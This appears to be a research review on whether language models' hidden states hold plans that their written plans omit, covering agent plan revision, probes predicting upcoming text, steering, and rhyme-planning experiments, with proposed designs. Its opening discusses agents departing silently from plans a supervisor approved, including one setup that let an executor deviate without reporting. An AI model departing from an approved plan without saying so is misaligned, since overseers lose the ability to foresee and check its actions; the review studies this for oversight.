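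Agents often have good reasons to depart from a plan, because they learn things while acting. Suppose an agent plans to take a mug from the countertop, but the mug is in a cabinet. The agent departs silently if it opens the cabinet without comment, and announces a revision if it first changes the planned step to "take the mug from the cabinet". Its actions are the same either way, but a person supervising it could foresee them only if it announced the change.

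The 0 to 3 scale treats an announced revision as replacing the step and a silent departure as leaving it unfinished. This is reasonable, but an agent that rewrote its plan before every action could score perfectly without committing to anything. Such revisions may partly explain why the revisable plans in the table above reached 100%. Reporting adherence to both the original and the current plan, along with the number of revisions, would be more informative. Jia and colleagues' framework for evaluating agents adds a useful check of whether a new plan deals with the problem that prompted it.

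Oota and colleagues' fixed-plan program practically required the model carrying out the plan to depart from it without saying so. The model that wrote the plan received instructions that the plan was final. But the model that carried out each step had instructions to treat it as "a HINT, not a rigid script", and to ignore it if the task needed something else. That model had to summarize what it had done, but did not have to mention any change. Some of the unfinished steps may therefore be the result of the model following these instructions.

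These instructions also weaken the researchers' claim that their programs automatically preserve the plan's structure. They base this claim on records of the programs issuing the steps in order, but a model can receive a step at the right point and still do something else.

### Editing a plan during the task

*DIFFUPLAN* (Zhou, Xiong and Tan, 2026) makes revising the plan an explicit action. Its agent answers questions that require several searches, and its plan is a numbered list of smaller questions. The agent can search, fill in an answer it has found, rewrite part of the plan or give its final answer. It uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in earlier text using what comes after it, so each edit replaces the old wording in place.

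In one example, the agent had to name a 2009 film featuring an actor from *Bad Samaritan*. It found that Robert Sheehan had made a film with Rupert Grint in Belfast, but the search result didn't include the title. The agent rewrote the second step of its plan to ask for the title of the 2009 film set in Belfast that featured both actors. Its next search used almost the same words as the revised step, and it found the answer, *Cherrybomb*.

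Zhou and colleagues compared editing the plan in place with adding a new version at the end. For a diffusion agent, editing in place raised the average score for word overlap with the correct answer from 47.80 to 50.24. For an otherwise similar model that writes from left to right, the score rose only from 49.54 to 50.01. The diffusion agent's improvement was largest, at 7.12 points, on questions where it had requested a plan rewrite when run with the method that adds new versions.

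These results show that editing the plan in place improved the answers, but not whether the agent followed the edited plan. In the film example, the agent had already written in its reasoning that it would search for the title using the plot and co-star, and that reasoning was still in its input when it searched. It might have made the same search without the edit.

A direct test would change only the edited step and leave the reasoning and search results alone. For example, an experimenter could change the step from finding the film's title to finding its director, and see whether the next search changed to match. They could also restore the step's old wording. If the agent still made the more specific search, that search would not have depended on the edit.

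## What hidden states reveal about coming paragraphs and events

An outline for a history of Lisbon can list the trams without specifying whether the passage will cover their engineering, the tourists who ride them or a strike by their drivers. When the model reaches that passage, one of these topics may already be much more likely than the others. If a probe can detect this in the model's hidden states, it has found a plan omission, meaning information about the coming text that is in the states but not in the outline.

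Several studies have used a model's hidden states to predict features of text it has not yet written. How to interpret their results depends on whether researchers could have predicted the same features from the plan, the user's request or the text so far.

### What a hidden state can add

Let X be the user's request, C the plan, T the text so far and Y the text still to come. An ordinary transformer computes its hidden state H from X, C and T. The conditional mutual information I(H; Y | C) is the average amount by which learning H reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows C. For someone who knows everything the model has in front of it, H adds nothing:

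I(H; Y | X, C, T) = 0

A model's hidden states contain no more information about coming paragraphs than the visible text does, because a reader with that text, a copy of the model and unlimited computing power could calculate the hidden states. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, similarly prove that the hidden states of BERT, an older language model, contain no more information about a property of a sentence than the sentence itself does. Their proof uses the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing data can't add information about something else.

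A hidden state can still contain information about the coming text that the plan lacks, in which case I(H; Y | C) is above zero. Suppose the user asks for a history of Lisbon for a six-year-old, and the plan doesn't mention the child. The hidden state depends on the request as well as the plan, so it can indicate that the sentences will be short.

This kind of plan omission is almost unavoidable. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that standard language models almost surely give different inputs different hidden states at the last token. In billions of comparisons across six models, they found no two inputs with the same state. If H identifies the whole input, then:

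I(H; Y | C) = I(X, T; Y | C)

The hidden state adds exactly the information about the coming text, beyond the plan, that the request and the text so far add. It adds some whenever either of them affects the coming text in a way the plan doesn't determine. This is nearly always true with a three-item outline, so we learn little about the model from a positive result.

In the more interesting kind of plan omission, the information is present in the text but hard to extract. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an encrypted document, which contains as much information about its topic as the original but is useless without the key. Similarly, a simple probe might read something from a hidden state that would take much more work to infer from the text.

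*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) makes this precise by restricting the reader to a set V of predictors, such as linear classifiers. The uncertainty about Y that remains after seeing R is the average error of the best predictor in the set:

U_V(Y | R) = min over f in V of the average of −log f(Y | R)

Hewitt and colleagues extend this to measure how much the hidden states H help predict Y beyond a baseline B, calculated as U_V(Y | B) − U_V(Y | B, H). The difference can be positive even when B is the entire visible text, because a linear classifier can't compute H from the text.

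To estimate it, they train two probes. One receives the baseline and the hidden state, and the other receives the baseline with zeros in place of the hidden state:

gain = score(B, H) − score(B, 0)

Comparing a probe trained on the hidden state (H) alone with one trained on the baseline (B) alone can be misleading. If H contained only information missing from B, its probe might still score worse than B's.

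### Comparing probes with readers of the text

A probe of hidden states can outperform a weak text classifier even when the information it uses is also in the text. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) predicted from the first step of a mathematical solution whether the final answer would be wrong. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen wrong solution would get a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one, which is 0.5 for guessing. A probe of the hidden states scored 0.79 and a classifier of the text scored 0.59. The researchers attribute the gap to information "present in hidden states but absent from text".

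The visible text as a whole must contain the information. The text classifier used only word frequencies from the first step, while the model computed its hidden state from both the problem and the first step. Harder problems lead to more errors, so some of the gap may come from information about the problem that the text classifier didn't have.

Stronger text baselines can remove such gaps. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examines methods in which a language model answers questions about another model's hidden states. On several tests of these methods, a model given only the original text did as well or better.

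The result depends on the reader. If the text reader were an exact copy of the writing model, it would compute the same hidden states, and the gap would disappear. A gap therefore shows that a particular reader missed something in the text. That can still matter, because a person checking a model's work may have only that reader.

### Predicting a response from its prompt

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, probed models before they had written the first word of a response. They tested eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, half of them trained to follow instructions, and larger models in some experiments. From the prompt's hidden states, small neural networks predicted:

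- the length of the response and the number of steps in a mathematical solution;
- the animal a model would introduce into a story, and the option it would choose after explaining its answer to a question;
- whether an answer would be correct, and whether the model's verdict on a factual claim would match the truth.

The probes did better than chance on all six. For length and number of steps, their predictions correlated strongly with the real values in the instruction-trained models and more weakly in the others. Probes trained on one dataset also worked on another, for example on a second collection of mathematics problems.

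The story task is much narrower than planning a plot. The model received the first sentence of a story and added one sentence introducing an animal. The probe classified among only four animals. That first sentence often makes some animals more likely than others, since a walk in the park suggests different animals from a trip to the sea.

Dong and colleagues conclude that the models plan parts of their responses in advance, but they mainly compare their results with chance, not with a predictor that reads the prompt. A text classifier could learn that a question about why oceans matter to the global ecosystem calls for a long answer, and that a complicated mathematics problem needs more steps than a simple one.

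The models also always chose the most probable next token, so each prompt completely determined the response, and an ideal predictor could have inferred all six features perfectly from the prompt alone. The experiment therefore measures only how easily the features can be read from the hidden states. Without a text baseline, it can't show whether they would have been harder to predict from the prompt.

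The probes' accuracy fell in the middle of the response and rose again towards the end. The researchers suggest that the model starts with an overview, then concentrates on the next few words, then returns to the larger aim. But the prompt is still part of the input in the middle of a response, so the information can't have gone away. The researchers trained these probes on states from the end of the prompt, and the same information may take a different form later. Training new probes at each position would test this.

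Dong and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers. Estimates from models without instruction training had almost no correlation with the real lengths. Most instruction-trained models did only slightly better, and far worse than the probes. This is some evidence that what a model writes about its coming response can leave out information in its hidden states. However, the probes were trained on many examples of real lengths, while the models had no comparable training in estimating them. The researchers also compared each estimate with a response from a separate run, in which they had not asked the model for an estimate.

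### Decoding the next paragraph

In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the content of a whole paragraph. They generated about a million texts with Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, and recorded its hidden states at the break before each paragraph.

The study used two methods to decode these hidden states. The continuation method copies the states into a new run of the same model, whose input contains only a start marker and a paragraph break, and the model then generates text. The embedding method uses a linear map to turn the states into an embedding of the next paragraph, which another program converts into text.

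The researchers compared the decoded text with the paragraph the model had originally written. The table shows the average similarity between their embeddings, where 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction.

| Source of the text | Similarity to the original paragraph |
|---|---|
| Blank input | 0.20 |
| Hidden states, continuation method | 0.43 |
| First five tokens of the original paragraph | 0.50 |
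| Hidden states, embedding method | 0.55 |
| All the preceding text | 0.82 |
| The original paragraph, converted to an embedding and back | 0.94 |

The hidden states were about as useful for predicting the paragraph's content as its first five tokens. On some measures they were closer to the first ten, and the paper summarizes the result as a lookahead of 5 to 10 tokens. An opening such as "The earthquake of 1755" reveals most of a paragraph's subject. The hidden states revealed about as much, but this doesn't mean that the probes recovered the next five words.

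Hidden states were much less informative about details. A language model judged that 76% of the paragraphs from the embedding method were at least in a field related to the original's, compared with 51% of those written from the first ten tokens. But only 3% of the embedding method's paragraphs shared details with some supporting facts, compared with 15% of those from the continuation method and 79% of those written with all the preceding text.

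The comparison with the first few tokens doesn't show how much a reader could have guessed from the earlier text. In an article about beekeeping, the next paragraph will probably be about beekeeping too. The prompts also specified a title and a few vague topics. A better comparison would train the same linear map on an embedding of the prompt and the preceding paragraphs. The 0.82 in the table shows how much information about the next paragraph this text contained, but only when the language model itself read it.

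Pochinkov and colleagues also looked for an outline of the whole text in the hidden states at the end of the prompt. Of the decoded outlines, 61% matched the real outline's subject at least slightly, and only 24% shared even minimal details with it. Even the subject matches are weak evidence of a plan, since the prompt had named the subject.

In a further test, Gemma 2 9B wrote two paragraphs on different topics, such as blockchain and Mayan architecture. The researchers applied the continuation method to the tokens around the paragraph break. Averaged over 20 pairs of topics, similarity to the second topic was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. The researchers conclude that the model forms its plan for a paragraph mostly at the break.

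The method could cause part of this jump. A model that continues from the middle of a sentence about blockchain will usually finish that sentence first, even if its hidden states also contain information about the next topic. The test shows when the second topic begins to dominate the continuation, but a probe may be able to detect that topic in the hidden states earlier.

### Events in 2,000 stories

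The October 2026 study *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* by Jung, Kim and colleagues includes the text comparison that the other two lack. Four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters each wrote 500 stories in response to the prompt "Write a long story". GPT-6 Sol then identified 23,355 important events and labelled each according to what changed:

- internal, a change in a character's thoughts, feelings or motives (54.5% of events);
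- social, a change in relationships or social structure (25.8%);
- world-state, a change in the outside world (58.1%).

An event can have more than one label. Three people checked the annotations in 30 of the stories, and a majority of them accepted 91.9% of the events.

At the end of each event, linear probes predicted the labels of the next event, the one after that, and so on. The researchers trained the probes on 300 stories per model, tested them on another 100, and scored them by average precision. This measures how well a probe ranks moments that precede, for example, a social event above moments that don't. A perfect ranking scores 1, and an uninformative one scores about the share of moments that precede such an event.

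For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of predictor on embeddings of the story so far. One version used a single embedding of the whole text, and another used the average of the embeddings of its parts. The table shows scores for predicting the next event, averaged over the three labels. The scores in the first two columns are derived from the differences the paper reports.

| Model | No information | Better text predictor | Hidden-state probe | Events ahead where the probe beat no information |
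|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.472 | 0.611 | 0.701 | 1–5 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.430 | 0.602 | 0.643 | 1–7 and 9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.472 | 0.673 | 0.754 | 1–9 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 0.466 | 0.575 | 0.656 | 1–4 and 6 |

The probes could predict event types at least four events ahead in every model, but they significantly outperformed both text predictors only for the next event. The longer-range predictions therefore don't by themselves show that the model had worked out a plot in advance. Even for the next event, the better text predictor achieved 57% to 81% of the probe's improvement over having no information.

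Much of the longer-range prediction may rely on information about the kind of story. A story about a failing marriage will probably have more social events than one about a shipwreck, both at the next event and five events later. A probe that detects the marriage can predict this without any information about a particular future scene. The labels are also too broad to distinguish a wedding from a betrayal, since both can count as social events.

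The advantage for the next event is more interesting, but it may not extend far into the story. Annotated events are on average 344 characters apart, or roughly 60 words, so the next event often begins within a few sentences. The text predictors may also have missed useful clues in the most recent sentences. For three of the models, an embedding of just the last three sentences did better than either main text predictor, but worse than the hidden-state probe.

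The probes showed no significant advantage at longer distances, but the test set may have been too small to detect one. It had only 100 stories per model, and few were long enough to test the greatest distances. Jung and colleagues also acknowledge that they compared the probes with particular embeddings, not with the best possible text predictor, and a stronger predictor could reduce the advantage for the next event.

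Results from other tasks also vary with how predictable the text is. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) probed models during written reasoning. Except in tasks whose reasoning follows a regular pattern, the probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time only for the next two steps.

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) compressed groups of hidden states into codes from a limited set instead of using a probe to predict the text. They then measured how much the codes for earlier and later parts of a text had in common. Hidden states contained information about text further ahead when the task required it, but mostly about the next token when local grammar governed the text. The states also held information about correct continuations that the model did not go on to write, so a probe scored against a single finished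 text could miss an alternative that was nearly as likely.

### Steering towards social events

Jung and colleagues next tested whether changing the hidden states would change the stories. They took the direction that their probe used to predict a social event and added it to the states at one layer, from the end of the prompt until the end of the story. In other runs they subtracted it or added a random direction of the same size.

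In OLMo, about 38% of events in the original stories were social. At the second-highest strength, adding the direction raised the average share by 17 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24. At the highest strength, the increase was 26 points and the decrease was 33, but seven of the 100 stories with the added direction had no identifiable events. Steering also changed how often the other two kinds of event occurred.

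Gemma had the highest probe scores of the four models, but steering it failed. In a pilot with 30 stories per condition, no steering strength moved the share of social events both up and down as intended. At the third-highest strength, adding and subtracting the direction both lowered the share. Most stories became repetitive or incoherent at that strength, and all of them did at the two highest.

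A probe can therefore predict something well without providing a useful way to control it. Yuan and colleagues found much the same for reasoning errors. Steering against the direction their probe had learned changed accuracy by −6 to +4 percentage points.

The success in OLMo is also limited evidence of planning. The intervention affected every token, so it might have made each sentence focus more on relationships, which would produce more social events without any plan. To find out whether the state at the end of one event influences the next, researchers would have to change the state only at that point, as *Where's the Plan?* does with rhymes.

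### Holding a written plan fixed

None of these models wrote from an outline. No published study seems to have held a written plan fixed and probed hidden states for upcoming content that the plan omits.

Mehta and Datta come closest to answering this question, but they varied whether an agent's plan was present, which is nearly the reverse of what it requires. Their probe predicted how much the hidden states differed with and without the plan, not what the agent would do next.

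The missing experiment would be practical with an open model. Information can bypass an outline by coming from the text so far or from the request, and each source needs a separate test.

To test the effect of the text so far, the model could write one outline for each of 2,000 requests, then begin ten drafts from each outline. For the Lisbon history, someone who had seen only the outline would first confirm that it didn't imply a strike. The experimenter would stop every draft just before the section on trams, and the model would write 20 versions of that section from each stopping point. A judge would record whether each version mentioned a strike. The full experiment would require 400,000 short passages, fewer than the million texts that Pochinkov and colleagues generated.

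The 20 versions give an estimate of how likely a strike is at that point. If the estimate is 80% for one draft and 20% for another from the same outline, a probe should be able to identify the draft with the higher estimate. Both drafts have the same request and outline, so a predictor given only those will be right half the time. The difference between the drafts needs to be checked with a fresh set of versions, since some differences will arise by chance.

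This method can't work before the first word of the draft, because at that point every text from the same request and outline has exactly the same hidden state. Only random choices during writing will make the texts differ. To test whether hidden states carry information from the request, the experimenter would attach the same outline to two requests, one of which mentions an interest in labour history. If strikes appeared more often in the drafts from that request, the experimenter could test whether a probe can predict this from the states at the end of the outline.

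In both tests, the hidden-state probe would need several competitors:

- a predictor that uses embeddings of the request, the outline and the text so far;
- a language model trained to make the same prediction from that text;
- the same kind of probe applied to the hidden states of a different language model as it reads the text.

The experimenter should also give each competitor the writer's hidden states, as in conditional probing, to check whether they add anything to the competitor's original input. All texts from one request should be in the same set, training or test, so that the probe can't succeed by memorizing requests. With pairs from 1,000 test requests, the standard error near chance would be about 1.6 percentage points, small enough to detect a five-point advantage over guessing.

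| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| No predictor does better than chance | These methods can't detect what makes the strike more likely |
| The text predictors do as well as the probe | The outline omits the strike, but a reader of the request and draft could anticipate it |
| The probe beats the embeddings, but not the other model's hidden states | The strike is predictable to any capable reader, and nothing about it is specific to the writing model |
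| The probe beats every competitor | The writing model's hidden states make the strike easier to predict than the text does |

The last result would give someone supervising the model a reason to monitor its hidden states as well as its outline. It would not show that the information in those states causes the model to write about the strike. Showing that would require changing the states.

Repeating the experiment with outlines of three, ten and thirty items would also show how much detail a plan needs. As the outline becomes more specific, the hidden states should add less to what can be predicted from the outline alone. If a probe could still predict important events that a thirty-item outline leaves out, a user who approved that outline would have been unaware of something the model was already likely to write.

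## Changing a hidden rhyme plan

Rhyming couplets are well suited to testing whether a model uses the information in its hidden states. The last word of the first line limits how the second line can end, and a program can check the rhyme with a pronouncing dictionary. The other words in the second line are much freer, but they have to lead up to the rhyme for the line to make sense.

The best-known example comes from a 2025 Anthropic study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have written the first six words and only then looked for a rhyme, or it could have chosen "rabbit" first and written the line to end with it.

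The Anthropic researchers broke the model's internal computation into features, each ideally standing for one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "a powerful habit" instead, so the words before the rhyme changed too. They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. However, they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined.

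### What counts as a hidden plan

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for planning. A hidden state must cause the model to write a particular word or concept later (forward planning). The same state must also cause the model to write words that prepare for that word or concept (backward planning).

The second condition rules out some cases that look like planning. A model completing "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so "Austin" doesn't influence the words leading up to it.

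*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar definition. A feature must promote a future word, and suppressing the feature must change the next word and at least one word between it and the future word, and must remove the future word from the text. This is a weaker test of preparation because the words in between only have to change, and any disturbance can change a model's wording without making it better suited to a new ending.

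Both definitions require more than a successful probe. Hanna and Ameisen illustrated the difference by repeating Dong and colleagues' test, in which a probe predicts the animal a model will introduce into a story. The probe again worked well on Llama 3 8B. They then replaced all the hidden states at the prompt's last token with those from a story that led to a different animal. In every model they tested, fewer than 10% of the stories switched to that animal. The replaced states evidently did not determine the choice, although the model could still attend to the original opening sentence and may have derived the animal from it.

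### The rhyme word and the line break

*Where's the Plan?* compares probing with patching in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, probes could predict the coming rhyme from the hidden state at the line break. In Gemma 3, these probes outperformed probes at the first word of the new line by 11 percentage points in the smallest model and 38 in the largest.

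For the patching test, the researchers copied hidden states between poems with different rhymes. In one pair, the first line of one poem ended in "fright" and the other in "fear". After a successful patch, the "fright" poem continued "and hoped that someone would appear". The table shows how often the rhyme switched when they patched every layer at one position, using five pairs of poems and 20 samples for each.

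| Model | Patching the last word of line one (%) | Patching the line break (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85 | 67 |
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75 | 2 |

Patching the last word worked in most of the models, but this is weak evidence of planning because the patch has much the same effect as changing the word the model reads. A model that looked back at the first line only when it had to produce a rhyme would also switch rhymes.

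The line break is more informative because it has no rhyme of its own, so the model must have computed or copied any rhyme information there. Only Gemma 3 27B depended on that information. In its early layers, patching the last word changed the rhyme. Around layer 30, that effect dropped sharply and patching the line break began to change the rhyme. The researchers traced the transfer to five attention heads, the components that move information between positions. Copying only those heads' contributions from the other poem changed the rhyme in 57% of samples, compared with 63% for copying the whole hidden state at the best single layer.

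The failure of line-break patching in the other models does not prove that they improvise, because the original rhyme word was still in the prompt and a model could retrieve the rhyme from it at any point in the second line. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) showed that even Gemma 3 27B can get the rhyme from either the rhyme word or the line break. The model could still rhyme well when they stopped later words from attending to only one of these, and it failed only when they blocked both.

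*Where's the Plan?* also tests only the first of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. Its patching prompts already contained the opening words of the second line. The researchers counted how often the rhyme changed but didn't check whether the remaining words led up to the new rhyme.

### Do the earlier words prepare for the rhyme?

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters choose earlier words to fit a planned word. They began with a task that requires planning only one word ahead. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "an" because "accountant" comes next. The smallest models always chose "a", while the largest usually chose "an" when it was correct. Strengthening the features for the planned word made models, including those with 4 and 8 billion parameters, much more likely to choose "an" in cases they had got wrong.

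At the end of a couplet's first line, the researchers weakened the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for a new one. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, while the largest model normally rhymes correctly about 60% of the time. The words before the rhyme changed too. As a control, the researchers measured how soon a line departs from the original from random sampling alone. Steering changed the line sooner than this in the two larger models, but not in the two smallest.

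The new words did not clearly prepare for the new rhyme, though. Let ℓ be the first line, *w* the original second line without its last word, *w′* the steered version, and *v* the steering. Hanna and Ameisen found that:

P(new rhyme | ℓ, w′, v) ≈ P(new rhyme | ℓ, w, v)

The steered model was about as likely to reach the new rhyme from the old words as from the new ones. The researchers conclude that these models plan forward but show little backward planning in couplets.

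Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion from 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They averaged the hidden states for lines with each rhyme and steered with the difference:

v = 1.5 · (average for new rhyme − average for old rhyme)

After the line "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", Gemma 2 9B's second line began "And stood for years, enduring". The model was more likely to end the line with "every trick" without steering, and with "sun and rain" when steered towards "rain".

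To test whether the earlier words in a line prepare for its rhyme, they removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model supply a new last word. This measures P(new rhyme | w′) without the first line or the steering to suggest a rhyme. Given unsteered lines, every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance. Given steered lines, the models produced the new rhyme about as often as they had produced the intended rhyme for unsteered lines.

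Both studies included Qwen-3 models, so the choice of models alone can't explain the disagreement. The tests also measure different things. In Hanna and Ameisen's comparison, the steering is still on when the model chooses the last word, so it may supply the rhyme whichever words come before. Maar and colleagues keep only those earlier words, without the steering, so their test is more sensitive to whether the words prepare for the rhyme.

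But a line can pass the more sensitive test even if the model didn't plan far ahead. If the model chooses a rhyme only two or three words before the end, a phrase such as "bathed in golden" will still point to "light". The poem's subject may also help, since a line about stars is likely to end in "night" or "bright" even if the model never planned a rhyme.

Other results from the two studies also suggest that the models plan a few words ahead. In the larger Qwen models, features that mark the approaching end of a line make the model look back for the rhyme. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carried most of the steering's effect in four examples, and the heads usually mattered only towards the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen found features for particular words that led the largest Qwen model to write whole phrases, such as "in the night" or "had a recurring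 dream". When they steered with such features in ordinary prose, only about 10% of the model's outputs were coherent, contained the word and prepared for it.

### Smaller models and other tasks

Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot couplet to Gemma 2 2B, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No group of features met their definition of planning. The features that promoted "habit" affected the output only just before that word was written, so the model seems to have improvised.

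The researchers examined 60 programming tasks that the same model solved. They classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and could not clearly classify the rest. In one task, the model had to write code that sorts pairs by their second item, which requires the index 1 later in the line. A feature promoting "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket and left out the rule.

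This example meets all three requirements, but they are not independent here, because the model has no place to write the "1" once it has closed the bracket. The stronger evidence is that a feature associated with "1" affected the comma at all.

A hidden plan can also lead a model to a wrong answer. On a task that required a formula for tetrahedral numbers, a version of Gemma 2 2B without instruction training had features for a "2" that belongs in the right formula and for a minus sign that led to a wrong one. The model wrote the wrong formula, but suppressing the minus-sign features made it write the right one.

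*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) tested the line break more thoroughly in small models. Injecting a word's feature there had a strong but brief effect. In one set of 720 lines from Gemma 2 2B, 703 began with the injected word "around." A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out," starts with the injected word but still ends with the poem's own rhyme.

These features might have been the wrong ones to change, so Jacopin also patched the whole hidden state from one poem into another. The two poems in each pair were identical up to the line break, except for the last word before it. Patching every layer at the line break gave the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching. The experiment could have detected a rate of about 1.4%. The line-break states in each pair differed, so they held some information about the preceding word, but the model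 hardly used it to choose the rhyme.

This agrees with the results for small models in *Where's the Plan?* and doesn't contradict Maar and colleagues' finding that they could steer even small models. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model they tested, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

Larger models tend to show more planning, but size does not determine where they store the rhyme. Gemma 2 9B stores it at the line break, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama model apparently does not, so architecture or training must also matter.

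### When the written plan names another word

The original first line stays in the prompt in these experiments, so they already test a hidden state against visible text. A few results suggest what happens when the text conflicts with a word the model has planned internally.

Hanna and Ameisen added the wrong verb to sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". The smaller Qwen models still gave the right number, as in "there are 1 dog", but the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models often changed the number to suit the verb. Maar and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B a similar problem whose answer was 3. Writing "is" into its reply never made it answer 1, but steering its hidden state towards 1 did so 58% of the time. That prompt was especially responsive, and over the whole test set, steering changed the number in at most 9% of cases. Whether the written text or the hidden state has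 more influence on the answer seems to depend on the model and the task.

A direct test could put a written plan in conflict with a hidden one. The design proposed below uses Gemma 3 27B because the model's internal state at the line break is known to affect the rhyme.

| | Written plan | First line |
|---|---|---|
| Poem to be completed | End line two with "train" | She waited at the window in the rain, |
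| Source of the hidden state | End line two with "light" | She waited at the window in the night, |

The experimenter would copy only the line-break state from the second poem into the first. All the text in the model's context would then favour "train", while the copied state would favour "light". The two words must not rhyme with each other, because steering controls a rhyme more easily than an exact word. When Maar and colleagues steered between "night" and "light", the probability of a given word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B.

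The first line supports the written plan, so the experimenter would also need to run the test without a plan. The plan's own contribution is:

P(rhymes with "night" | patch, no plan) − P(rhymes with "night" | patch, plan says "train")

If the plan lowered this probability from 60% to 10%, it would have overcome most of the hidden state's influence. The test would also need a filler instruction as a control. Unpatched runs would confirm that the model normally follows the plan, and patching in a state from an unrelated sentence would show whether patching itself disrupts the poem.

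The words before the rhyme matter as much as the rhyme itself. The lines below are invented examples of the possible outcomes.

| Second line | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| and listened for the whistle of the train | The visible text governs both the ending and the words before it |
| until the street was full of morning light | The hidden state governs the whole line, against the written plan |
| until the street was full of morning train | The hidden state shapes the approach, but the written plan supplies the last word |
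| and listened for the whistle of the light | The written plan shapes the approach, but the hidden state determines the ending |

One line could fit any of these patterns by chance, so the experimenter would compare how often each appears across many poems. Endings such as "flight" would suggest that the copied state held only a sound, while frequent use of "light" itself would suggest that it also held the planned word.

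If most lines ended in "train", the model could still have a hidden plan, because it might reread the written plan after the line break and form new hidden states from it. If most ended in "light", the result would show only that the copied state can override the written plan when an experimenter makes them conflict. Normally, the model computes the line-break state from the written plan and the first line, so the state and the plan should usually agree.

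To look for conflicts that occur without patching, the experimenter could train a probe to predict the coming rhyme from the hidden state at the line break, then run it on unpatched poems with written plans. The experimenter would examine the lines where the probe predicted a different rhyme from the one in the plan. If those lines usually ended as the probe predicted, the written plan would be an unreliable guide in the cases where checking the hidden state could help.
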